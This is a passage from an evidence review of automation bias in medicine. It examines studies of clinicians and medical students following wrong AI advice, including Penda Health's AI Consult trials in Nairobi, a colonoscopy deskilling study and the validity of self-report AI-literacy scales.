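Supervision might teach trainees to question AI output before they have to use it alone. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students through 12 months of clinical rotations in which senior doctors supervised their use of AI diagnostic tools. The students completed questionnaires at the start, after six months and after a year. After adjusting for earlier scores, students who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis at the start had higher AI literacy at six months, and students with higher AI literacy at six months had higher critical-thinking scores at the end. Overall, students whose initial participation was one standard deviation higher scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in critical thinking a year later.

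Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of that association to AI literacy, but their figures are inconsistent. They report an indirect effect of 0.142 out of a total of 0.237, which is 60%. The indirect effect should equal the product of its two links (0.341 and 0.289), which is 0.099, or about 42% of the total. The direction of the association doesn't depend on this calculation, but the share due to AI literacy is unclear.

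More importantly, all three measures were self-reports, as Ong and colleagues point out. A student who becomes more confident over the year may give higher ratings on every questionnaire without getting any better at catching an AI's mistakes. The researchers never gave the students wrong advice to see how they would respond. Keener students may also have sought out the AI tools and developed faster as thinkers.

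Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain why these students seemed to benefit from AI while those in the trial by Teng and colleagues did not. The year-long study could not test this because every student in it had supervision. The results may also differ because one study asked students to rate themselves and the other marked their answers.

### What best explains the differences

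Liu and colleagues write that people are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify. The prescribing experiment tested something close to this in students. Its simple scenarios had three medicines and six pieces of information, while the complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces of information. When an alert was missing, students overlooked the dangerous medicine in 79% of simple scenarios and 75% of complex ones. They followed false alarms in 69% of simple scenarios and 64% of complex ones. But when students worked without alerts, they missed dangers about as often in simple scenarios (46%) as in complex ones (48%). The complex scenarios may therefore not have made checking much harder, which makes the experiment weak evidence against difficulty as an explanation.

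There is better evidence that people follow wrong advice because they lack knowledge about the case at hand. On the full set of eardrum images, students did about as well without AI as doctors with up to ten years' experience, and the two groups responded fairly similarly to wrong advice. The students in the trial by Teng and colleagues, who did little better than guessing, were very easily persuaded by a plausible explanation. At Imperial, the share of students who recognised a wrong answer ranged from 59% for a case of blood in the urine to 83% for an abnormal heart rhythm. Experience can't easily explain that range, because the students were all in the same year of medical school. The Romanian residents changed 27% of the ratings they had made with a confidence of 2, but only 3.6% of those made with a confidence of 5.

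Knowledge and difficulty are hard to separate, because how difficult a case is to check depends partly on how much the person knows about it. The prescribing experiment, which provided a drug reference, showed that having the information available isn't enough.

Inexperience may also contribute to automation bias, as the aneurysm and mammography experiments suggested. None of these studies separates the effects of inexperience from those of youth, so the argument about growing up with technology remains untested.

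A better experiment would use cases that students and specialists get right equally often on their own, then give both groups the same wrong advice. If students still switched from right to wrong answers more often, experience itself would be protecting the specialists. For now, the best-supported explanation for the difference is limited subject knowledge, which can also affect a senior doctor working outside their specialty. Years of training are therefore a poor substitute for testing how someone responds to wrong advice in the kind of case they will handle.

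## What can be observed when clinicians use AI in everyday practice

Researchers who plant errors know which advice is wrong, but on a ward nobody knows at the time, and it may become clear only weeks later or never. A typical software log records what the system recommended and whether the clinician accepted it, but it seldom includes the clinician's own answer from before they saw the advice.

Hospitals can easily measure the share of recommendations that clinicians follow (the acceptance rate) and the share they reject (the override rate). Suppose two wards use the same tool and each receives 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong.

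| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 830 of 900 | 770 of 900 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 85% | 85% |

Staff on ward B accept four times as much wrong advice, but the acceptance rates are identical. Even the 80 harmful acceptances don't measure automation bias, since they may include mistakes the staff would have made without the tool. Changes over time are ambiguous too, since a rising acceptance rate may mean staff have learned the tool is good or have stopped checking it.

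### Wrong advice in Nairobi's clinics

Little evidence comes from tools in routine use. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, call the effects on clinical decisions and patient outcomes uncertain. The most detailed evidence on what clinicians do with wrong advice comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

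Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o. In the 2024 version, clinicians wrote their notes, then clicked a button to get advice, so the notes they wrote before clicking are a rough record of their first answer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48. In one case, a clinician followed such advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

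Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not necessarily indicate severe automation bias. The 58% is the share of harmful recommendations that showed up in the final notes. The 22% appears to be the share of risky initial notes in which the tool helped to reduce the risk (118 of 547).

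Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Beneficial advice usually involved changing the clinician's plan. A clinician who never read the advice would therefore seem to follow the harmful endorsements and reject the useful corrections. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of consultations, so inertia may explain much of the gap. The endorsements may still have done harm, but without a control group nobody can tell how often.

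Whether advice counts as harmful also depends on the reviewer. One reviewer flagged 10 of the 37 most serious cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team had checked 99 outputs earlier in 2024 and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of the outputs had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

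### When managers reward acceptance

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but can leave their decision unchanged. Managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last signal was red, which is similar to an override rate. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good, then began coaching clinicians and showing them how their rates compared with their peers'.

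This may well have helped patients. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool, and Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from rated a sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access. (OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

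The left-in-red rate has a serious flaw as a measure of safe use, though, because the model determines when the red signal goes away. A clinician therefore scores worse for rightly overriding a wrong alert than for giving in to it. The records are also an imperfect guide to what happened to the patient, because some clinicians wrote their notes when the patient might already have collected the medicines. Penda had to coach them to write notes during the visit.

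Ignoring alerts can also harm patients. In *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, Sofi reports two deaths during the study that were potentially preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts. One of the cases had several red alerts.

The invisible version, which Penda calls shadow mode, could help researchers measure automation bias in real care. It logs the alerts that clinicians would have seen, which gives an unaided baseline from the same clinics. Reviewers could pick out the wrong alerts and compare how often clinicians did what those alerts recommended when the alerts were visible and when they were hidden. The difference would be how often the tool caused commission errors.

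### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later pragmatic trial, one run under ordinary working conditions. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

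Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The difference probably reversed after adjustment because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

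The trial makes a large effect on treatment failure unlikely, but it can't isolate automation bias, because harm from wrong advice and benefit from right advice could cancel out. It was also too small to detect rare harms, since the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinical officers with AI wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). But the software let them copy the AI's suggestions into the notes, so better notes may not reflect better judgement.

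An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 consultations with red alerts:

| What the panel assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | 918 definitely or mostly safe, 40 neutral, 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe |
| What the clinical officer did | 195 followed it fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
| Whether that decision was justified | 284 justified, 716 not justified |

The acceptance rate here is either 20% or 77%, depending on whether partial acceptance counts. Neither figure is a good measure of the quality of the decisions. Clinical officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 decisions, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions followed some of it. At most 42 of those could have involved unsafe advice. The most common fault was probably following only part of good advice, which is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias.

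There were 42 unsafe recommendations among the 52 clinical officers in the AI group, fewer than one each on average and far too few to identify individuals prone to commission errors. Reviewing red alerts also misses the omission errors that occur when the tool shows green for a patient in danger.

Another result of the trial shows how hard omission errors are to recognise. Clinical officers with AI identified fewer patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes than those without it (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had recognised that some patients were already diabetic rather than at risk. But the records would show the same drop if clinical officers had stopped looking for risks that the tool didn't mention. The drop may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number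 of tests.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Because the doctors had no AI output to rely on in these colonoscopies, the drop is not evidence of automation bias, although it is easy to mistake for it.

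The software was off in both sets of colonoscopies, so if AI caused the drop, it did so through deskilling. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have had to study colonoscopies done with the software on and count the adenomas that both the software and the doctor missed, perhaps by having a second doctor repeat the examination.

It is uncertain whether AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the findings. Sánchez names general trends over time, the season and differences between the patients in the two periods. Differences in age and sex probably don't explain the drop, because it is slightly larger in the study's regression, which included both (odds ratio 0.69), than in the raw counts (0.73). But the patients could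 have differed in other ways, such as why they needed a colonoscopy.

The colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution, because their detection rate of 25.3%, reported in Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, was also below the original 28.4%. In two randomised trials that Sánchez summarises, similar software raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate with and without AI. The endoscopists may also have lost some skill, with the software making up for only part of the loss. Or the software may help less in routine use than in trials. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent real-world studies raise this doubt.

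According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently. The team also did not test whether detection would recover. The study is a reasonable warning about deskilling, but a trial that randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI, then tested both groups without it, would provide much stronger evidence.

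### What staff notice in colleagues

Colleagues may notice habits that don't appear in the records. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one medical AI expert. A few had seen automation bias in colleagues. One described "a tendency among some reviewers to just buy the AI's decision", and another thought younger professionals were more easily influenced. Participants attributed this to some colleagues trusting the AI more than themselves and others finding it easier to click and move on than to check.

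The second explanation suggests something to look for in the logs. Clinicians who accept complex recommendations within a few seconds probably haven't checked them.

But the interviews can't show how common the problem is. Khumalo and Alaqra deliberately recruited people familiar with AI, partly through professional networks and referrals. Someone who sees a colleague agree with the AI may not know whether the AI was wrong or whether the colleague had already reached the same conclusion. Clinicians may also find the bias easier to see in others than in themselves. One participant was confident of never trusting the AI blindly, but the people who followed wrong advice in the experiments might have said the same.

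Worry about AI is no better as a measure. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance, but this figure doesn't show how many have lost any.

### From a test score to real care

None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised links a person's test score to their later errors with AI in real care. Nor does the trial by Agweyu and colleagues or their review of harmful advice. Sánchez was not searching specifically for this link, so a study of it may exist elsewhere.

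The practical obstacle is the number of records experts would have to read. If 7.8% of consultations contain harmful advice, as in the 2024 review, experts would have to read about 256 consultations to find 20 examples for one clinician. For 50 clinicians, they would have to read roughly 12,800, nearly nine times as many as the 2024 reviewers read. Penda's clinicians saw a median of about 400 patients each in 11 weeks, so a large network could supply the cases if someone paid for the reviews.

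Researchers could test clinicians first, then check whether those with higher scores followed wrong AI advice less often at work without rejecting correct advice more often. It is plausible that doctors who catch planted errors in an examination will also make fewer errors with AI at work, but this is still untested.

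## Questionnaires on AI literacy, readiness and over-reliance

Self-report scales have multiplied, probably in part because a whole year group of medical students can fill in a questionnaire in about ten minutes, while having experts review thousands of consultations is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy in Medical and Health-Professions Education* (2026), a review that sorted 957 papers by topic, counted 5 papers on AI-literacy scales and attitudes from 2023 and 2024, and 105 from 2025 and the first half of 2026. *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers*, a review of 12 studies, found that researchers mostly measured literacy by self-report and seldom by performance.

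Such scales can help a medical school decide what to teach, but it is much less clear whether people who score high are more likely to catch an AI's mistakes.

### How researchers build a scale

The Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale for Medical Students (MAIRS-MS) is a Turkish questionnaire, developed in the usual way, that researchers in several countries have translated. Karaca, Çalışkan and Demir (2021) asked 94 people from medicine, computer science, law and ethics, including some medical students, what would make a student ready for medical AI. The 75 who replied gave 220 phrases or sentences, which the researchers merged into 41 statements. They cut these to 27 on expert advice and had two students check that the wording was clear. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

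The next step is exploratory factor analysis, a way to find groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Karaca and colleagues used ratings from 544 medical students at one university. Students who said they could define the basic concepts of data science also tended to say they could explain how AI systems are trained, so the two statements probably share a factor. Each statement has a loading on each factor, a number much like a correlation. The data-science statement loads 0.78 on the first factor and less than 0.16 on the other three, so it clearly belongs to the first. A statement about organising workflows according to the logic of AI loads 0.46 on the first factor and 0.37 on the second, so it is less clear which factor it belongs to.

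Karaca and colleagues dropped five statements that fitted badly and sorted the remaining 22 into four groups, which they named cognition, ability, vision and ethics. The analysis produces the groups, but the names are the researchers' interpretation. They then used a confirmatory factor analysis to test whether answers from 321 students at a second university fitted the same groups. The fit was passable, with an RMSEA (a common measure of misfit) of 0.094, just under the limit of 0.10 that they had set.

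No one checked whether students who said they could explain how AI systems are trained could actually do so. Karaca and colleagues acknowledge this and call what they measure "perceived readiness".

### What a high Cronbach's alpha proves

Nearly every paper on these scales reports Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to different statements agree. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often treat anything above 0.7 as adequate. In its simplest form, with k for the number of statements and r for the average correlation between them:

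Alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula shows that alpha rises with the number of statements. MAIRS-MS has an alpha of 0.877 for all 22 statements but only 0.632 for the three on ethics. The ethics alpha is lower only because there are so few statements. They correlate more strongly with each other than the statements in the full scale do, with an average correlation, calculated from alpha, of about 0.36 compared with about 0.24.

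A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures a single thing either. In *Measuring AI literacy in medical students*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed a 32-statement scale with 518 students at a Taiwanese medical college. The scale had a very high alpha of 0.96, but a model with one general factor fitted the answers poorly (RMSEA 0.140). A model with nine related factors fitted much better (0.064). Two students with the same total could therefore have quite different strengths. Lin and colleagues treat an RMSEA below 0.08 as good, a limit the original MAIRS-MS would not have met.

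Alpha also depends on who answers the questionnaire. *Inclusive Leadership, Psychological Safety, AI Readiness, and Nurses' AI Literacy* used a 20-statement Chinese version of the readiness scale and found an alpha of 0.966, compared with 0.778 in earlier research. The higher figure means that each nurse tended to answer all the statements similarly. Each may have been equally ready in every respect, or may have applied a general feeling about AI to every statement.

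For a test of safe use, the most serious limitation is that alpha can't detect overconfidence. If every student rated themselves one point too high on every statement, and no rating was capped by the top of the scale, alpha would be the same. If only some students did so, alpha could even rise, because their inflated answers would be consistent across statements. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't detect overconfidence either. *Psychometric Properties of the Chinese Version of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness* (2026) reports a test-retest reliability of 0.95, which shows that students rated themselves consistently, but they could have misjudged themselves in the same way both times.

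### What the main scales ask

None of the 22 statements in MAIRS-MS is about noticing that an AI has given a wrong answer. The closest is probably "I can explain the limitations of AI technology", but a student could truthfully agree with it and still accept a false diagnosis. Others, such as being able to define the basic concepts of statistics, are less relevant. Karaca and colleagues collected their data in June 2020, when few students would have thought of medical AI as answering questions in fluent prose.

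Translations of the scale also differ in length. *Psychometric evaluation of Persian version of medical artificial intelligence readiness scale* reduced it to 20 statements, while *Psychometric properties of the persian version of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness* kept all 22, so two Iranian medical schools could report totals that can't be compared. *Translation and psychometric validation of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Readiness Scale (MAIRS-MS)*, which validated a Chinese version, warns that people might mistake scores for definitive signs of competence. The same caution applies to the results of Yang and colleagues' year-long study of clinical rotations, which used an adapted readiness scale.

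Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2024), in *Medical students’ AI literacy and attitudes towards AI*, surveyed 377 students at two German medical schools with two scales. The Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) has 31 statements on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application, such as being able to give examples of contact with AI in daily life, each rated from 1 to 7. The other scale measures acceptance and fear of AI with five statements. The researchers also included a bogus statement claiming to be one of the world's top 10 AI researchers, and excluded the seven students who at least partly agreed with it. This check catches careless or joking answers, but not students who sincerely overestimate their AI literacy.

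Students at the two schools rated their technical understanding at 2.85 and 2.50 out of 7, and their critical appraisal at 4.99 and 4.83. Laupichler and colleagues conclude that courses should focus more on technical aspects, but the ratings could also mean that students most need teaching in critical appraisal, where they felt more confident. Students know they can't explain a machine-learning method they have never heard of, but they usually get no sign when they miss a wrong answer. The low technical ratings are therefore likely to be more accurate than the high appraisal ratings, especially as 91% of these students had never taken an AI course.

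The three SNAIL subscales also correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.93, so students who rated themselves highly on one aspect of AI literacy tended to do so on the others. Self-rated literacy correlated strongly with positive attitudes to AI. Enthusiastic students may have learned more, or may simply have rated themselves more generously.

The scale by Lin and colleagues has nine domains, which they group under competence, relatedness and autonomy, the three needs in a theory of motivation called self-determination theory. Several domains describe a student's surroundings or outlook more than ability. One statement is about whether teachers emphasise learning through medical AI. Another, from the domain of optimism and resilience, reads "even in uncertain situations, I expect the best outcomes". A student prone to automation bias might well agree with this and would then get a higher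 literacy score. The domain on algorithms covers finding errors in a program's logic, but not in advice about a patient.

*AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* (Li, Tsuei and Wu, 2026) used a much shorter instrument in a national survey of 80,355 students at 109 medical schools. (The abstract gives 80,335, but the tables add up to the higher number.) Four questions covered knowledge, two attitude and three behaviour. On scales from 0 to 100, students averaged 76.0 for knowledge, 71.6 for attitude and 32.5 for behaviour. Students rated their own proficiency, mostly as medium or high, so the 76.0 is not a percentage of correct answers.

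One result suggests that such ratings might be misleading. Students at China's elite "Double First-Class" universities had higher entrance-exam scores than other students (594 against 547 on average) and used AI slightly more, but rated their AI knowledge lower (72.6 against 76.5). They may have known less, had a better idea of how much there was to know, or compared themselves with stronger classmates. The survey had no knowledge test that could settle this, and its very large sample doesn't help, because more answers to the same question make the average more precise but not more accurate.

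Half of the behaviour score comes from how often students use AI, and the other half from what they use it for. A student who pastes every assignment into a chatbot and copies the result could therefore outscore one who uses it weekly and checks everything.

*Academic AI overreliance scale* (Oleas, Rodas and Alarcón Rubio, 2026) tried to measure over-reliance itself in two samples of 437 health-sciences students at a private university in Ecuador. Students rate 22 statements from "never happens to me" to "always happens to me". The statements form two groups. Cognitive reliance covers handing over academic reasoning and synthesis to AI, and emotional-dysregulated reliance covers distress or difficulty studying when AI is unavailable. The groups had alphas of 0.88 and 0.94. They correlated at 0.87, so it is debatable whether they are separate.

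This kind of over-reliance is different from accepting wrong advice. A student who uses AI to start every essay and feels lost without it might still check each claim, while a student who seldom uses it might accept its answers without checking them. The scale could be useful in research on whether AI use weakens independent study, but a low score would not show that someone is safe from automation bias.

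A few scales do ask about judging AI output. *Association between artificial intelligence literacy and empathic behavior among nursing interns* used a scale of 12 statements, four of them about the ability to assess the accuracy and credibility of generative AI output. These four are more relevant to automation bias, but the interns rated their own ability.

| Scale | Domains | Is spotting wrong output covered? | Validity evidence |
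|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRS-MS (Karaca and colleagues) | Cognition, ability, vision, ethics | No, only AI's limitations in general | Expert review, factor analysis, internal consistency, comparable scores for men and women |
| SNAIL (Laupichler and colleagues) | Technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical application | Indirectly, through AI's risks and weaknesses | Expert survey, factor analysis, internal consistency, some evidence on links with other measures and change after teaching |
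| AI Literacy Scale for Medical Students (Lin and colleagues) | Nine, including knowledge, algorithms, social norms, ethics, and optimism and resilience | Errors in program logic, not in clinical advice | Expert review, factor analysis on separate samples, internal consistency |
| National Chinese survey (Li and colleagues) | Knowledge, attitude, behaviour | No | Factor analysis, internal consistency |
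| Academic AI Overreliance Scale (Oleas and colleagues) | Cognitive reliance, emotional-dysregulated reliance | Not as a domain | Expert review, factor analysis on separate samples, internal consistency, comparable scores for men and women |

None of these five studies gave the students wrong advice to test whether those with better scores were more likely to catch it.

### What reviews of the scales found

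*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) assessed 16 scales, 13 of them self-report, against COSMIN, a set of standards for health questionnaires. Most had good evidence of internal consistency and of a sound factor structure, which researchers can get by giving a questionnaire to one large group once. Few studies had done the extra work of testing content validity (whether the statements cover the right things and make sense to the people who answer them) or responsiveness (whether scores change when literacy changes). None had tested measurement error, the amount by which a person's score varies for reasons unrelated to their literacy.

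There is some evidence that SNAIL is responsive, but on a self-report scale, higher scores after a course may only mean that students think they have learned something.

Lintner also found no tests of cross-cultural validity, which would show whether a score means the same thing in different countries. The average MAIRS-MS total was 88.3 among the Turkish students and 63.1 in a Persian validation study. The 25-point gap could reflect a worrying difference in readiness, but it could also come from the translation, what students had heard about AI, or how willing they were to rate themselves highly. Without such a test, we can't tell how much each contributed.

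*Medical Students’ Attitudes, Perceptions, and Self-Reported Familiarity With AI in Health Care* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 96 surveys with more than 45,000 medical students in 37 countries. On average, 63.3% of students said they were familiar with AI or knew about it. But the prediction interval, the range where the true figure for another comparable group would probably fall, ran from 7.8% to 100%, so a medical school can learn almost nothing about its own students from the average. For trust in AI-assisted decisions, the average was 50.6% and the interval ran from 7.3% to 93.3%.

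Some of this spread must be real, since the surveys cover different countries and years, and medical students in 2026 have seen far more AI than those in 2019. Much of it probably comes from differences in the questions. "Familiar with AI" might mean having heard of machine learning in one survey and using ChatGPT in another. The meta-analysis rated the certainty of the evidence as very low in all nine areas it covered, partly because the surveys relied on self-report and often used unvalidated or adapted questionnaires. It also warns against treating attitudes or familiarity as a proxy for AI literacy.

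### A workshop that raised self-ratings

The danger arises in practice when a school uses such a scale to judge its own teaching. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a three-hour workshop for fifth-year students at National Taiwan University. The students practised writing prompts, discussed cognitive biases, and compared ChatGPT's answers with those in two clinical reference tools, UpToDate and DynaMed. Immediately before and after the workshop, 139 of them rated their own AI literacy on 20 statements.

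The average score rose from 3.57 to 4.23 out of 5, and the score for evaluating AI rose from 3.45 to 4.23. These gains don't show that the students had become safer users of AI, because nobody tested whether they caught more errors. The scores could also have risen for other reasons. The students had just spent three hours learning to question ChatGPT, so they would have known which answers their teachers hoped to see, and the teachers were also the assessors. The workshop may also have changed what students understood by "evaluating AI", so a 4 afterwards may not have meant the same as a 4 before. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and interpret the gains only as changes in perceived competence.

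The workshop may still have worked, since it taught students to check answers against a reliable source, and some described this in interviews as their first step. But the questionnaire scores would look much the same if it had mainly taught students to feel competent, and confidence without skill could make them check less. In the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though the physicians had been trained in AI.

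A better evaluation would not have been very difficult. The workshop ran in 13 sessions over about a year, with a new group of 11 to 13 students each time. The researchers could have given the same cases, with a mix of right and wrong advice, to students who had attended and students still waiting to attend, then compared how well each group distinguished right advice from wrong.

The scores would be even less suitable for decisions about individuals, which is where measurement error matters. A rough estimate comes from the standard deviation before the workshop (0.64) and the scale's alpha (0.93):

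Standard error = 0.64 × √(1 − 0.93) ≈ 0.17

With a pass mark of 4.0, a student who scored 3.8 could easily get 4.1 on a slightly different set of statements. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because alpha doesn't account for day-to-day changes. Candidates who need 4.0 to pass can also raise their scores by ticking higher boxes.

### Self-ratings compared with what people do

People's ratings of their own AI literacy give some indication of how much they know. *Meta AI literacy scale*, a validation study of the questionnaire that the Taiwanese researchers adapted, found that people who rated their AI literacy higher also did better on a test of AI knowledge. The link seemed to come from the part of the questionnaire where people rate what they know and understand about AI. But judging one's own knowledge is a more modest skill than noticing, in the middle of a task, that a plausible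 answer is wrong.

Self-ratings did worse when the outcome was performance with a chatbot. *GLAT* (2024) examined how well students did on chatbot-supported tasks, after allowing for their baseline performance and their skill at reading charts and other visualisations. Scores on a knowledge test of generative AI predicted how well they did, but their self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did not. This doesn't prove that self-ratings are useless, since a weak relationship can escape detection. It does suggest that a school able to use only one of the two should choose the test. (Doing well with a chatbot is also not quite the same as resisting its errors.)

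*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* makes the most direct comparison between self-reported and actual reliance. After each task with ChatGPT, undergraduates rated four statements about its influence on them, such as whether they would probably have answered differently without it. Their ratings were internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.88. But among students who worked without reflection questions, perceived reliance correlated only 0.24 with whether their final answer matched ChatGPT's, which means the two measures shared about 6% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Among students who answered the reflection questions, the correlation was 0.51, or about 26% shared variation.

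A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean poor self-knowledge, because the study counted students as relying on ChatGPT even when they had already chosen the same answer themselves. Those students could truthfully say the advice had made no difference. The inconsistency in the study's averages also makes the exact correlations doubtful.

The study also concludes that students without the reflection questions underestimated their reliance, but its method can't support that claim. It converted both measures to standard scores, which express how far each student is from the average. These scores allow a comparison between the groups, but they can't show that a rating of 5 out of 7 is too low for someone who agreed with ChatGPT on 59% of tasks.

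Confidence was also a poor indicator of performance. Students who used ChatGPT alone ended up more confident than those who also answered the reflection questions (76.1 against 72.3 out of 100), but they were slightly less accurate (72.4% against 75.1%) and accepted far more wrong advice.

The same experiment offers some evidence for self-report. Before the tasks, students rated their AI literacy on six statements, including whether they could evaluate AI output and detect unsupported claims. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had about 19% lower odds of accepting wrong advice. At that higher score, a typical student without the reflection questions would accept about 57% of wrong recommendations instead of 62%. The link may not be due to AI literacy, since students who are good at reasoning tasks might both rate themselves higher and need ChatGPT less.

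The odds of accepting wrong advice, however, rose by about 20% for each standard deviation of prior AI use. If medical students behave similarly, a scale that counts frequent use as literacy will give some of its best scores to people who are easier to mislead. Even the more relevant six-statement rating separates students by only about five percentage points, which might help researchers compare large groups but is far too little to identify which students would follow a wrong recommendation.

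## Tests that score what learners do

Li and colleagues used self-ratings in their survey of Chinese medical students, but they call for objective measures based on observable AI use, possibly in set scenarios. Medical schools already have several formats that could be used for this, from multiple-choice papers to a supervisor's judgement on the ward. The formats closest to clinical work are probably best at bringing out automation bias, but they make it harder to tell why a candidate went wrong.

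### Knowledge tests with right answers

On a knowledge test, candidates can't raise their scores just by feeling confident. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) describes one for teachers. Its internal consistency was 0.862 on KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for questions with right and wrong answers. The study used a Rasch model, which places people and questions on one scale, so that the chance of a right answer depends only on the distance between them:

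Chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The average teacher, at −0.60 on this scale, would have about a 77% chance of answering the easiest question (−1.83) correctly and a 15% chance on the hardest (1.1). But 19 teachers scored above 5, where the chance of answering even the hardest question correctly is about 98%. The study describes this as a possible ceiling effect, meaning that the test was too easy to separate the best teachers from one another. If nobody supervised the test, some of these 19 may also have used a chatbot. A ceiling matters less in certification, where examiners mainly need to tell people just above the pass mark from people just below it.

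It is less clear how well such knowledge carries over to practical work. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), a general AI-literacy test predicted performance on two competition tasks less well than another multiple-choice test did. Students also got one of the general test's questions, about the limitations of AI, wrong more often after a course than before it. The question depended on a definition of "weak" and "strong" AI that didn't match how people use the terms, so it evidently tested vocabulary rather than caution. The researchers removed it but kept four other questions that correlated weakly with the total score, because those questions looked relevant.

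Neither test was designed for clinicians, nor was the one in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which is for general use. A clinical version could be worthwhile, since a doctor who doesn't know that models can fail on unusual patients has less reason to check their output. But candidates answer questions about AI without receiving any AI advice they could wrongly follow, so their scores don't show whether they resist automation bias, though they may reflect knowledge that helps people do so.

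Examiners can test the behaviour more directly by having candidates mark an AI's answers. Waldock and colleagues had the final-year students at Imperial College do this and also name the information that settled each question. The extra step matters because someone who guesses between "right" and "wrong" will be correct half the time. On a question about jaundice, about a quarter of the students who reached the correct verdict gave a vague or inaccurate reason.

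*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) used a similar task with 142 trainee general practitioners and 87 errors that ChatGPT itself seems to have made. The trainees detected errors with an average accuracy of 55.0% and had a d′ of 0.39. With that d′ and no bias toward flagging or accepting answers, a trainee would flag about 58% of wrong answers and 42% of right ones. The study reported response bias separately, which helps distinguish skill from general suspicion of AI.

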